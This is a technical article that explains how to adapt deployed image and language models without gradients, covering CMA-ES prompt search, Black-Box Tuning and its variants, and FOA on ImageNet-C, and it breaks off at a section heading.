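# Adapting Deployed Models with Forward Passes Only: Derivative-Free Prompt Search and Activation Shifting

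## Why deployed models need adapting and often cannot use gradients

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model to unlabelled inputs while the model is in use. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, and most of their methods update the model as ordinary training does, by computing a loss and its gradient and then moving the parameters a small step. Phones, microcontrollers and commercial prediction services can run a model from input to output, which is called a forward pass, but they often cannot compute the gradients these methods need. Forward-only adaptation methods use only forward passes.

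A classifier in a small outdoor camera might be trained on clear photographs, then have to cope with a fogged lens, fading light and sensor noise. In *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of damage affects ViT-Base, a widely used image classifier. The model correctly classifies 85.17% of clean pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but only 55.5% of damaged versions of such pictures. They ran the model at full 32-bit precision, so none of that loss comes from compressing it for a small device.

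The damaged pictures come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. Researchers usually report the average over all 15 kinds at the highest level, and the 55.5% is that average. ViT-Base's accuracy varies widely by corruption. It is 77.7% with changed brightness, 35.6% with glass blur and 32.6% with altered contrast.

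A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In symbols, the training pictures come from a distribution $P(x)$ and the pictures in use from another, $Q(x)$. The right answers do not change, so a picture of a dog in fog should still be classified as a dog. Developers can prepare for some shifts by training on artificially damaged pictures, but they have to guess the damage in advance. If they guess wrong, nobody supplies correct labels for the pictures the model receives in use.

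Test-time adaptation tries to close the gap with the incoming pictures alone. Researchers normally study it in an online setting: small batches of unlabelled pictures arrive in order, each batch arrives once, and the model has to answer for a batch when it comes, with no second attempt after it has improved. Accuracy therefore includes the early batches, on which the model has hardly adapted yet. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-0*, describe the usual update as one small step against the gradient for each batch:

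$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the parameters before and after the step, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the current batch, or an estimate of it.

Without labels, the loss cannot measure error directly, so it has to measure something that tends to correlate with error. The most common choice is the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the model spreads it evenly. Lowering entropy makes the model more confident, which helps if the model already leans toward the right class and hurts if it leans toward a wrong one. When Niu and colleagues ran TENT, the best-known entropy method, on ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from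 55.5% to 59.6%, but accuracy on the fog images fell from 65.7% to 2.3%.

### The vision transformer

ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and a few of its parts matter for everything that follows. The model cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. The model adds one more, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch. All the tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens and then processes every token separately. In the notation of Niu and colleagues,

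$$\mathbf{E}_i = L_i(\mathbf{E}_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathrm{Head}(\mathbf{e}_N^0),$$

where $\mathbf{E}_i$ is the set of tokens after layer $i$, $N$ is the number of layers, and $\mathbf{e}_N^0$ is the CLS token after the last of them. The classifier head turns that one vector into a score for each class. By then the CLS token has collected information from the whole picture, so a correction to it acts directly on the prediction. The intermediate values at any point in the network are its activations.

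Inside the layers sit normalization layers. Each one rescales a token so that its 768 values have mean zero and unit spread, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned offsets. In ViT-Base these normalization parameters number about 38,000, out of some 87 million parameters in total. That makes them a convenient thing to adapt: there are few of them, and they reach every depth of the network. (Older convolutional networks use batch normalization instead, which standardizes each channel with a mean and variance recorded during training.)

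A transformer also accepts extra tokens, so one can place a few additional vectors before the ordinary ones without changing any weights. These vectors form a prompt, which here means a list of numbers, not text, that the later layers mix in with the picture. Niu and colleagues use three prompt vectors, for a total of 2,304 numbers to adjust.

### What backpropagation needs

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient of a loss with respect to every parameter. It runs backwards through the network, layer by layer, using the chain rule. Take a layer that computes $a_{i+1} = W a_i + b$, and suppose the backward run has already produced $\delta = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_{i+1}$, the effect of the layer's output on the loss. Three quantities follow:

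$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \delta\, a_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} = W^{\top}\delta.$$

The gradient for a layer's weights depends on $a_i$, the layer's input in the forward pass. The software must therefore keep $a_i$ in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer, and it must do this for every layer at once. During plain inference, it can overwrite $a_i$ as soon as no later layer uses it.

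These stored activations take up far more memory than the weights. *Less Memory Means smaller GPUs* (2024) reports that they account for 91.8% of training memory on average across common vision architectures, and that memory use peaks at the end of the forward pass, when the software has stored every activation and released none. In *NeuroFlux* (2024), MobileNet, a network built for mobile devices, needs 830 MB for activations when training on batches of 256 images, while inference fits in under 35 MB.

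Updating fewer parameters saves less memory than one might expect. *TinyTL* (2020) points out that the gradient for an offset $b$ does not involve $a_i$, so a method that trains only offsets can drop many stored activations. But some nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, need their own stored inputs to pass the gradient back, and the gradient for a normalization scale contains the normalized activation that the scale multiplies. TENT updates only the normalization parameters, well under a thousandth of the model, yet Niu and colleagues measured its memory use at 5,165 MB on batches of 64, compared with 819 MB for the same model without adaptation.

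### Five obstacles, and how firm each one is

Papers on forward-only adaptation tend to list their reasons for avoiding gradients together. Chen and colleagues, for instance, name edge devices, quantized models, specialized accelerators and black-box models. Some of these obstacles rule out gradients entirely, which makes a forward-only method the only option. Others can be overcome with money or engineering, so a forward-only method is just the cheaper option.

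A shortage of memory restricts the batch size, the model and the choice of parameters to update. It can make gradient-based adaptation not worthwhile, but it does not rule out gradients in general. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) tried four gradient-based methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose graphics processor shares 8 GB of memory with the main processor. None of the methods fit in memory with batches of 64 images, but three did with batches of 16. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a training engine for microcontrollers that works within 256 KB by updating only part of the network.

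The software on the device can be a harder limit. Products often run their models in an inference runtime, a program that only executes finished models. Rehan and colleagues explain that such a runtime lacks the record of operations needed to derive a backward pass, a high-precision copy of the weights that could take small updates, and the running values that an optimizer keeps. Google states the restriction in its documentation for LiteRT for Microcontrollers, its runtime for the smallest chips: "On device training is not supported".

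Google provides more support for training on larger devices. A converted LiteRT model typically has only an inference function, but Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* shows developers how to add a training function before conversion. ONNX Runtime, another widely used runtime, also supports on-device training if developers generate the necessary files offline first. The product's developers can therefore make training possible with some extra work, but someone who receives only the finished inference file would have to replace the software.

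The obstacle that comes up most often in this literature is quantization, the practice of storing a model's weights and activations in few bits so that it runs faster and takes less space. A quantizer replaces each value $x$ by the nearest point on a fixed grid. Cha and colleagues write it as

$$Q(x) = s\,\bigl(\mathrm{clip}(\lfloor x/s \rceil + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}) - z\bigr).$$

The scale $s$ is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rceil$ mean rounding to the nearest integer. The zero-point $z$ moves the grid to where the values lie, and clipping keeps the result within the available codes (64 for 6 bits). Developers commonly choose $s$ and $z$ after training, using a small set of clean images, and then freeze them. Quantization blocks gradients and also increases the accuracy loss under distribution shift. With 6-bit weights and 6-bit activations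 (W6A6), ViT-Base gets only 47.7% on ImageNet-C.

Quantized models round their values, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. With a scale of 0.1, for example, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. Where the output jumps from one rounded value to the next, the derivative does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss to a parameter, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, accordingly call backpropagation unsupported on quantized models, and *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) likewise describes gradient methods as incompatible with them.

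Quantized models can still use gradients with the straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual in the forward pass but treats the derivative of rounding as one instead of zero in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is inexact but often accurate enough to learn from. Cha and colleagues added such an estimator to the W6A6 model and ran TENT, SAR, EATA and SPA on it. All four improved on the unadapted model's 47.7%, with results ranging from 49.8% for SAR to 59.1% for SPA.

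However, they did this in simulation, using software that stores the quantized values as ordinary floating-point numbers and can therefore differentiate the operations around the rounding. The integer routines on a real accelerator provide no backward pass. Rehan and colleagues acknowledge that some systems can train quantized networks on microcontrollers, which they do by adding back the training components that an inference runtime leaves out. So the rounding itself has a workaround, and the remaining obstacle is mostly missing software and the resources needed to provide it.

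A few chips go further and build the weights into the circuit. *HaShiFlex* (2025) proposes a vision accelerator of this type, with each layer laid out in its own area of the chip, so that no weights need storing or moving. The company Taalas has wired the language model Llama 3.1 8B into its HC1 chip, which Bajic presents in *The path to ubiquitous AI* as the company's first product.

No optimizer, with or without gradients, can change weights that are wired into the chip. The prompt can still change, because it is an input rather than a weight. Designers can also deliberately leave room for adaptation. *HaShiFlex* allows some fine-tuning, and Bajic reports that the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices that add a correction to the fixed ones. If the chip runs only inference, somebody has to train those adapters elsewhere.

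The last obstacle is lack of access. Companies offer many strong models only as a service. The customer sends a picture over the internet and gets back class probabilities, but cannot get the model's gradients. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, which allows backpropagation. Gray-box access covers some internal values, such as tokens or features. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs.

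Most forward-only methods are not black-box methods, although the name can suggest that they are. Inserting a prompt among the tokens or comparing activations with those from training requires access to the tokens or activations, which a customer of a remote service does not have. The customer can still search for changes to the input image, but the service charges for every attempt. Zhang and colleagues put a typical evolutionary search at 28 calls per image. On one commercial service, their own method, BETA, gained 5.2 points for about $0.40, while a gradient-free search needed more than $100 to perform comparably.

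BETA gets around this obstacle by using gradients from a small second model that runs on the customer's own machine. It mixes the small model's predictions with those of the remote model, then backpropagates through the small one to find a helpful change to the picture. On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of a ViT-Base treated as a black box from 55.5% to 62.6%, with one call to the remote model per picture. The July 2026 survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) still lists unsupervised adaptation under strict black-box access as a largely open problem. BETA seems to be real progress on it, but it requires the customer's machine to run backpropagation, which the outdoor camera cannot do.

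### The methods used for comparison

Eight methods published between 2021 and 2025 recur as yardsticks in the experiments on forward-only adaptation. Six of them use gradients:

- TENT lowers the entropy of the predictions by updating the normalization parameters.
- SAR does the same, but leaves out unreliable samples and uses an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss.
- EATA also minimizes entropy, only on samples with confident and non-redundant predictions, and penalizes forgetting.
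- CoTTA trains the model to agree with a slowly changing average of itself, which makes its predictions from augmented pictures.
- MEMO makes many altered copies of each picture and trains the model toward one confident answer across them.
- SPA trains the model to predict the same for a picture and for two perturbed versions of it.

The other two need only forward passes and do not search for anything:

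- T3A keeps the network as it is and adjusts the classifier with prototypes, typical feature vectors for each class that it builds up from the test pictures.
- LAME changes only the output probabilities.

Niu and colleagues found that T3A and LAME did little to improve a full-precision ViT-Base. On ImageNet-C, T3A reached 56.9% accuracy and LAME 54.1%, compared with 55.5% for the unadapted model and 59.6% to 62.7% for TENT, CoTTA and SAR. The researchers attribute this to T3A and LAME never using the model's response to a test image to improve any adjustable parameters. This is plausible, but both methods also act only at the end of the network, and the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

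Later forward-only methods fall into two families, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates by whether a method runs an optimization loop. The first family uses such a loop to search over a few numbers, such as the entries of a prompt. It tries several settings with forward passes, scores each without labels, and moves toward the settings that score better. The second family corrects activations directly. It compares their statistics on the incoming pictures with statistics recorded beforehand on data like the training data, then shifts the activations back by the difference, usually within the same forward pass that produces the prediction.

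## How an evolution strategy finds a prompt without gradients

Forward-only methods that search for a prompt usually use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced this general-purpose optimizer in 1996 for problems where one can compute how good a solution is but not which direction would improve it. Researchers first used it to tune prompts for language models in 2022, with labelled examples, and later applied it to unlabelled images.

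### One generation, step by step

CMA-ES needs a fitness function $f$, which takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a score, with lower scores being better. In prompt search, the list is the prompt, and each score costs one forward pass on a batch of data. The search proceeds in rounds called generations. From one generation to the next it keeps a mean $m$, which is its current best guess, a step size $\sigma$, and a covariance matrix $C$, which describes the shape of the cloud of new guesses around the mean. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling rule for a population of $K$ candidates:

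$$x_k = m + \sigma\, y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix, the cloud is round. Any other $C$ stretches it into an ellipsoid, so the search takes longer steps in some directions than in others.

CMA-ES then scores all $K$ candidates and sorts them from best to worst. Write $y_{i:K}$ for the step that led to the $i$-th best candidate. The mean moves by a weighted average of the best steps:

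$$\langle y \rangle_w = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:K}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \sigma \langle y \rangle_w.$$

By default $\mu$ is half the population. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_\mu$ are positive, add up to one, and are larger for better candidates.

In a small example, the fitness is $f(p_1, p_2) = (p_1 - 2)^2 + (p_2 - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $(2, 1)$. The search gets only the scores, not this formula. It starts at $(0, 0)$, where the score is 5. The four candidates are simple points instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic easy.

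| Candidate | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 |

With equal weights, the best two candidates move the mean to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the score is $2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$, half its starting value after four evaluations. A gradient step would have moved straight toward $(2, 1)$, and the search moved about 18 degrees off that direction. Hansen's default weights for four candidates, roughly 0.80 and 0.20, would move the mean to $(0.80, 0.20)$, where the score is about 2.08.

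The candidate $(1, 0)$ scores 2, better than either new mean. CMA-ES still continues from the average, which includes progress in both coordinates and depends less on one lucky sample.

### Adapting the step size and the shape

A fixed step size would be too small at the start of a search or too large at the end. CMA-ES adjusts it by keeping a fading sum of its recent moves, the evolution path $p_\sigma$:

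$$p_\sigma \leftarrow (1 - c_\sigma)\, p_\sigma + a(c_\sigma)\, C^{-1/2} \langle y \rangle_w,$$

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathsf{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0, I) \rVert} - 1 \right) \right).$$

The constant $c_\sigma$ sets how fast old moves fade, and $d_\sigma$, which is close to one, damps the change in $\sigma$. The factor $a(c) = \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c\,(2 - c)}$ scales the newest move so that, if the ranking were random, the path's typical length would not depend on $c$. Here $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i^2$ measures how many candidates effectively contribute to the average. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ undoes the stretching of the cloud, so moves in different directions are comparable.

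The second formula compares the path's length with the length it would have if the ranking were random, about $\sqrt{n}$. If recent moves all point the same way, the path is long and $\sigma$ grows, because fewer, larger steps would have covered the same distance. If the moves cancel out, the path is short and $\sigma$ shrinks, because the search is jumping back and forth across a low point.

The covariance update uses a similar path, $p_c$, without the unstretching:

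$$p_c \leftarrow (1 - c_c)\, p_c + a(c_c)\, \langle y \rangle_w,$$

$$C \leftarrow \Bigl(1 - c_1 - c_\mu \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\Bigr) C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, y_{i:K}\, y_{i:K}^{\top}.$$

The first term fades the old shape. The second stretches the cloud along the direction in which the mean has been travelling, and the third stretches it along the steps that did well in this generation. The worse half of the candidates gets negative weights here, which narrow the cloud along the steps that did badly. (Hansen's full version also rescales those negative weights, to keep $C$ a valid covariance matrix, and pauses $p_c$ while $p_\sigma$ is unusually long.)

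In the example, suppose the search has no memory of earlier moves ($c_c = 1$), uses only the path term, and sets $c_1 = 0.2$. Two equally weighted candidates give $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 2$, so $p_c = \sqrt{2}\,(0.5, 0.5)$, and the round starting cloud becomes

$$C = 0.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

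The variance is now 1.0 along the diagonal on which the mean just moved and 0.8 across it, so the next candidates will tend to lie further out along that diagonal, roughly where the low point is.

These formulas use the scores only to rank the candidates, so the result would be the same if the worst candidate had scored a million instead of 10, or if every score were multiplied by a thousand. This makes CMA-ES robust to a badly scaled fitness function. Rounding inside a quantized model also does no harm as long as candidates still get different scores. Ties are a problem, though, because candidates that all get the same score can't be ranked. In that case, Hansen advises reconsidering the fitness function.

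### Why the number of dimensions matters

CMA-ES learns a symmetric $n \times n$ covariance matrix, which has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries. Its default population is only $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$, so the number of entries it has to learn grows far faster with $n$ than the number of candidates it evaluates in each generation.

| Numbers to search ($n$) | Entries in the covariance | Default population |
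|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 500 | 125,250 | 22 |
| 2,304 (three ViT-Base prompt vectors) | about 2.7 million | 27 |
| 51,200 (50 prompt vectors of 1,024 numbers) | about 1.3 billion | 36 |

With so few candidates per generation, the matrix has to change slowly, or it degenerates. Hansen recommends a learning rate $c_\mu$ of about $\mu_{\text{eff}}/n^2$, so CMA-ES needs on the order of $n^2/\mu_{\text{eff}}$ generations to replace most of the matrix. For 500 numbers and a population of 20, this is roughly 40,000 generations. The path term can be much quicker in one special case, when the score changes far more slowly along one direction than along all the others. CMA-ES can then learn to stretch the cloud along that direction in a number of evaluations proportional to $n$.

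The search's own arithmetic also takes longer as $n$, the number of values being searched, grows. Hansen quotes a running time of about $3(n+5)^2 \times 10^{-8}$ seconds per evaluation on a Pentium 4, a desktop processor of the early 2000s. That is 8 milliseconds for 500 values and 79 seconds for 51,200. A modern machine is much faster, but the larger search still takes about 10,000 times as long per evaluation.

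### Black-Box Tuning

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) brought CMA-ES to prompts in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. They considered a customer who has a few labelled examples of a task and can reach a large language model only through an interface. The customer sends texts with a prompt, and the interface returns the model's scores for the possible answers but no gradients.

The tasks were classification problems rewritten as fill-in-the-blank questions. To judge a film review, for instance, the customer appends "It was" and a blank, then checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "bad" as the missing word. The search looks for a prompt that makes the model rank the right word first on more of the labelled examples.

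Their model was RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. They used a prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers, which is far too many for CMA-ES. So they searched over a vector $z$ of only 500 numbers and computed the prompt from it:

$$p = A z + p_0.$$

Here $p_0$ is a starting prompt made of 50 randomly chosen words from the model's vocabulary, and $A$ is a random projection, a matrix with 51,200 rows and 500 columns whose entries are drawn at random once and then kept fixed. CMA-ES can therefore move the prompt only within a flat, randomly oriented 500-dimensional slice of the full space.

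Searching only a slice of the space can exclude the best solution. In the two-number example, if the search may only use points of the form $(z, z)$, the best it can reach is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which scores 0.5 instead of 0. But suppose the fitness were $(p_1 + p_2 - 3)^2$, which depends only on the sum. Then $(1.5, 1.5)$ would be a perfect solution, and almost any other line through the starting point would contain one too. A random slice works when the problem depends on far fewer combinations of numbers than it has numbers, which researchers call having a low intrinsic dimension. Sun and colleagues had some reason to expect a low intrinsic dimension, because Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer had reported in 2021 that tuning RoBERTa through a random projection of a few hundred numbers could achieve 90% of the performance of tuning all its parameters.

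The search used a population of 20 and a budget of 8,000 queries, each of which scored one candidate prompt on the whole training set. The training set contained 16 labelled examples per class, or 32 for a two-class task, and a separate labelled validation set was the same size. The seven tasks covered sentiment (SST-2 and Yelp), news and encyclopedia topics (AG's News and DBPedia), paraphrase (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE). The table gives accuracy in percent, except for MRPC, where it gives the F1 score, also out of 100.

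| Task | Hand-written prompt | Prompt tuned with gradients | Black-Box Tuning | Whole model tuned with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.8 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| Yelp | 89.7 | 61.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| AG's News | 77.0 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 86.4 |
| DBPedia | 41.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 98.0 |
| MRPC | 67.4 | 51.6 | 61.6 | 77.4 |
| SNLI | 31.1 | 36.1 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| RTE | 51.6 | 54.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
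| Average | 62.6 | 63.5 | 73.0 | 78.9 |

Black-Box Tuning beat gradient-based prompt tuning by almost ten points on average, which is surprising because it uses less information. More than three quarters of that gap comes from the two sentiment tasks, where the gradient-tuned prompt did worse than the hand-written one. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits such small training sets. Their training curves for SST-2 fit this explanation, since Adam, a standard gradient optimizer, lowered the training loss faster than CMA-ES but did slightly worse on the validation examples. On AG's News, however, Adam did better on both measures. These results are good evidence that CMA-ES can find useful prompts, but weaker evidence that searching is better than using gradients, because the gradient baseline was barely better than no tuning.

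The paper's abstract also reports that the method beats full model tuning. This holds only when the three sentence-pair tasks start from a prompt already trained on a related dataset, which raises the average from 73.0 to 83.9. That prompt was trained with gradients, and full model tuning did not get the same extra training.

On SST-2, Black-Box Tuning needed 3.0 GB of memory on the server, compared with 5.3 GB for gradient-based prompt tuning and 7.3 GB for tuning the whole model. It took 10.1 minutes, or 6.1 with a faster inference runtime, compared with 15.9 minutes for gradient-based prompt tuning and 9.8 for tuning the whole model.

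Two of the paper's side experiments are relevant to later work. As a fitness function, plain accuracy did much worse than cross-entropy, which also measures how strongly the model prefers the right word. With 32 examples, accuracy can take only 33 values, so many candidates tie. The number of dimensions also mattered. Slices of 100 dimensions tended to miss good prompts, and slices of 1,000 could lead to prompts that did well only on the training examples.

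At 20 candidates per generation, a budget of 8,000 queries allows 400 generations, about 1% of the 40,000 that CMA-ES would need to relearn its covariance matrix at Hansen's default rates. The cloud of candidates must therefore have stayed close to round, except perhaps along a few directions that the path term could learn quickly. The moving mean and changing step size probably produced most of the improvement, and adapting the covariance matrix may have contributed little.

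### Prompts in every layer, low-rank modules and borrowed gradients

Black-Box Tuning places its prompt only at the model's input. *BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) adds 50 prompt vectors at each of RoBERTa's 24 layers, or 1.2 million numbers in total. Each layer has its own random matrix and its own CMA-ES search over 500 numbers, and the method updates one layer at a time, from bottom to top. Sun and colleagues justify searching each layer separately by noting that each layer adds its result to its input, so the model's output is a sum of contributions from all the layers. The layers are not fully independent, because each one's input depends on those below it, but the approach worked in practice, while using a single projection for all layers at once did not.

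Without a pre-trained prompt, BBTv2 averaged 79.0 on the same seven tasks, about the same as tuning the whole model. The paper also corrects the earlier DBPedia result for the original method, which had used 20,000 queries. With the standard 8,000, the original method scored 80.0 on DBPedia instead of 87.8, which lowers its average to 71.9.

The distribution of the random matrix also matters. With two other language models, BERT and BART, the original distribution led to perfect accuracy on the SST-2 training examples but almost no improvement on the validation examples. BBTv2 instead draws the matrix from a normal distribution whose spread makes the resulting prompts resemble the model's word vectors or, in the higher layers, its internal activations.

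The search can also look for changes to a model's weights instead of a prompt. In *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Jin, Liu and Tan (2024) adjusted the layers that mix information between words. They used low-rank adapters, which write each weight correction as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and generated those matrices from a short vector by random projection. With 6,000 queries, CMA-ES reached an average of 80.0. The fireworks algorithm, which samples bursts of candidates around several points at once, reached 81.5. Training the same kind of correction with gradients gave 78.0.

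Searching still lagged behind gradients on tasks with many classes. On DBPedia, which has 14, the best gradient method in these comparisons was 4.35 points ahead of BBTv2. Han, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *When Gradient Descent Meets Derivative-Free Optimization*, therefore trained a small student model to imitate the remote one and used gradients through the student to train a network that writes prompts. The final prompt is a weighted mix of two parts:

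$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{GD}} + (1 - \alpha)(p_0 + A z),$$

where $p_{\text{GD}}$ comes from that network and CMA-ES supplies $z$. Like BETA, this method relies on a small second model for its gradients.

Using the model's answers better helped about as much as any change to the search. In *Make Prompt-based Black-Box Tuning Colorful*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2023) reached 81.3 with three additions to BBTv2. They averaged over several label words per class, started from a written instruction plus the training example that worked best as a demonstration, and switched partway from CMA-ES to a slower search that adjusts one dimension at a time. When they removed each addition in turn on three tasks, losing the better starting point hurt most on two of them, lowering accuracy by 1.3 points on AG's News and 1.6 on RTE.

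That paper also notes that some commercial models return only text, with no loss or scores for the possible answers. Users of these models cannot search over continuous prompts and can only try different wordings.

### Whether the random projection helps

Cai, Huang and He (2026) questioned the projection itself in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*. They first tested Black-Box Tuning's assumption that prompts have a low intrinsic dimension. They computed gradients at 5,000 random prompts, only for analysis, and estimated how many dimensions those gradients occupy. The estimate levelled off at about 250 whether the prompt had 5 vectors or 100, so the assumption seems correct.

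A random slice may still miss the best prompts. To check, Cai and colleagues shortened the prompt to 5 vectors, or 5,120 numbers, which made it barely feasible to run CMA-ES in the full space. They compared this with a search in a random 500-dimensional slice, using the same starting point and 10,000 evaluations for each search. The full search reached a lower training loss on all seven tasks, for example 0.0073 against 0.0310 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

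They also found that the two solutions were about 1.4 times as far from each other as the full-space solution was from the start, and took this as a sign that the slice misdirects the search. This second finding is less convincing, because two steps of equal length at right angles end $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ step lengths apart, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Two full-space searches with different random seeds might well have ended just as far apart.

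Their alternative drops both the projection and the covariance matrix. It samples with equal spread in every direction of the full 51,200-dimensional space and adapts only the step size, at a rate suited to 500 dimensions. With 5,000 evaluations, it roughly matched Black-Box Tuning's training loss on most tasks, which supports the suspicion that the covariance matrix contributed little to that method. However, it did slightly worse on test examples in five of the seven tasks. The random projection may limit which prompts the search can reach and thereby make overfitting harder.

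Cai and colleagues fixed this by adding a fitness term that rewards the model for giving most of its probability to the possible answers, such as "great" and "terrible", instead of to unrelated words. With this term, the better version of their method beat Black-Box Tuning on all seven tasks, for example by 90.4% to 88.0% on SST-2. But they report the best of five weights for the term on each task, and on SST-2 the largest weight gives only 77.8%. They also never added the term to Black-Box Tuning, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from leaving out the projection.

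Accuracy is still modest overall. The same method reached 58.6% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. Other work goes beyond prompts. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) proposes fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning, and *EA4LLM* (2025) proposes optimizing them with evolutionary algorithms, without gradients.

### Labels and repeated passes

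All of these searches had correct labels, so a lower score meant that the model was closer to the right answers on the training examples, and a labelled validation set could show when further searching had stopped helping. The outdoor camera has no labels. If its fitness function were the entropy of the predictions, CMA-ES would rank a prompt that produces confident but wrong predictions above one that produces correct predictions with less confidence.

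The searches could also reuse the same data any number of times. On SST-2, a full search runs each of the 32 training sentences through the model 8,000 times. Every candidate in every generation is scored on the same sentences, so its score depends only on the prompt and contains no noise. The BBTv2 paper gives this as the reason CMA-ES works in this setting, and predicts that training on changing batches would require a different optimizer. Hansen likewise warns that the step-size rule does not find near-optimal step sizes when the fitness is very noisy.

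The camera can compare 20 prompts fairly on one batch of pictures, but the next generation has to use a different batch, and a prompt may rank first only because it suited the previous one. With one generation per batch of 64 pictures, running 400 generations, as Black-Box Tuning does, would take 25,600 pictures.

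## Searching for a prompt on an unlabelled stream

Forward-Optimization Adaptation (FOA) (Niu et al., 2024) uses CMA-ES to search for a prompt on a stream of unlabelled images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes it as the pioneer of forward-only adaptation. In place of labels, FOA uses source statistics, which are the means and standard deviations of the model's activations on undamaged images, recorded beforehand. Because each batch arrives only once, FOA runs a single generation of the search per batch and outputs the predictions from one of the candidate prompts it has just tried.

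### One batch, step by step

FOA puts its three prompt vectors in front of the other tokens, before the first layer. CMA-ES searches their 2,304 numbers directly, without the random projection that Black-Box Tuning needed for its 51,200. The search starts with a mean of zero, a round cloud of candidates and a step size of one. For every batch of 64 pictures it then goes through five steps:

1. CMA-ES draws 28 candidate prompts from its current cloud.
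2. The model runs on the whole batch once with each candidate. The software records the class probabilities and the CLS token after each of the 12 layers.
3. The fitness function turns each of the 28 runs into one score.
4. CMA-ES ranks the scores and updates its mean, step size and covariance matrix once.
5. The device outputs the predictions from the run with the best score.

The complete method also shifts the final CLS token toward its source mean before classification, but the prompt search works without that shift.

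Step 5 needs no extra forward pass, because the model has already computed these predictions. The mean of the cloud might do slightly better. Hansen remarks in the CMA-ES tutorial's sample code that the mean should be even better than the best candidate of the last generation. Using it would take a 29th pass per batch.

The update in step 4 helps only later batches. Each batch benefits from the updates from earlier batches and from the choice among 28 candidate prompts. The first batch has no earlier updates to build on, so the device answers it with the best of 28 random prompts.

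Each corruption in ImageNet-C has 50,000 images, split into 782 batches. FOA runs one generation per batch, so each corruption takes 782 generations, about twice as many as Black-Box Tuning runs, and 21,896 forward passes, each on a single batch.

Niu and colleagues use 28 candidates, although Hansen's formula gives 27.2, or 27 after rounding down. The difference hardly matters, since accuracy on images with Gaussian noise plateaus above 15 candidates.

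### Why entropy alone rewards confident nonsense

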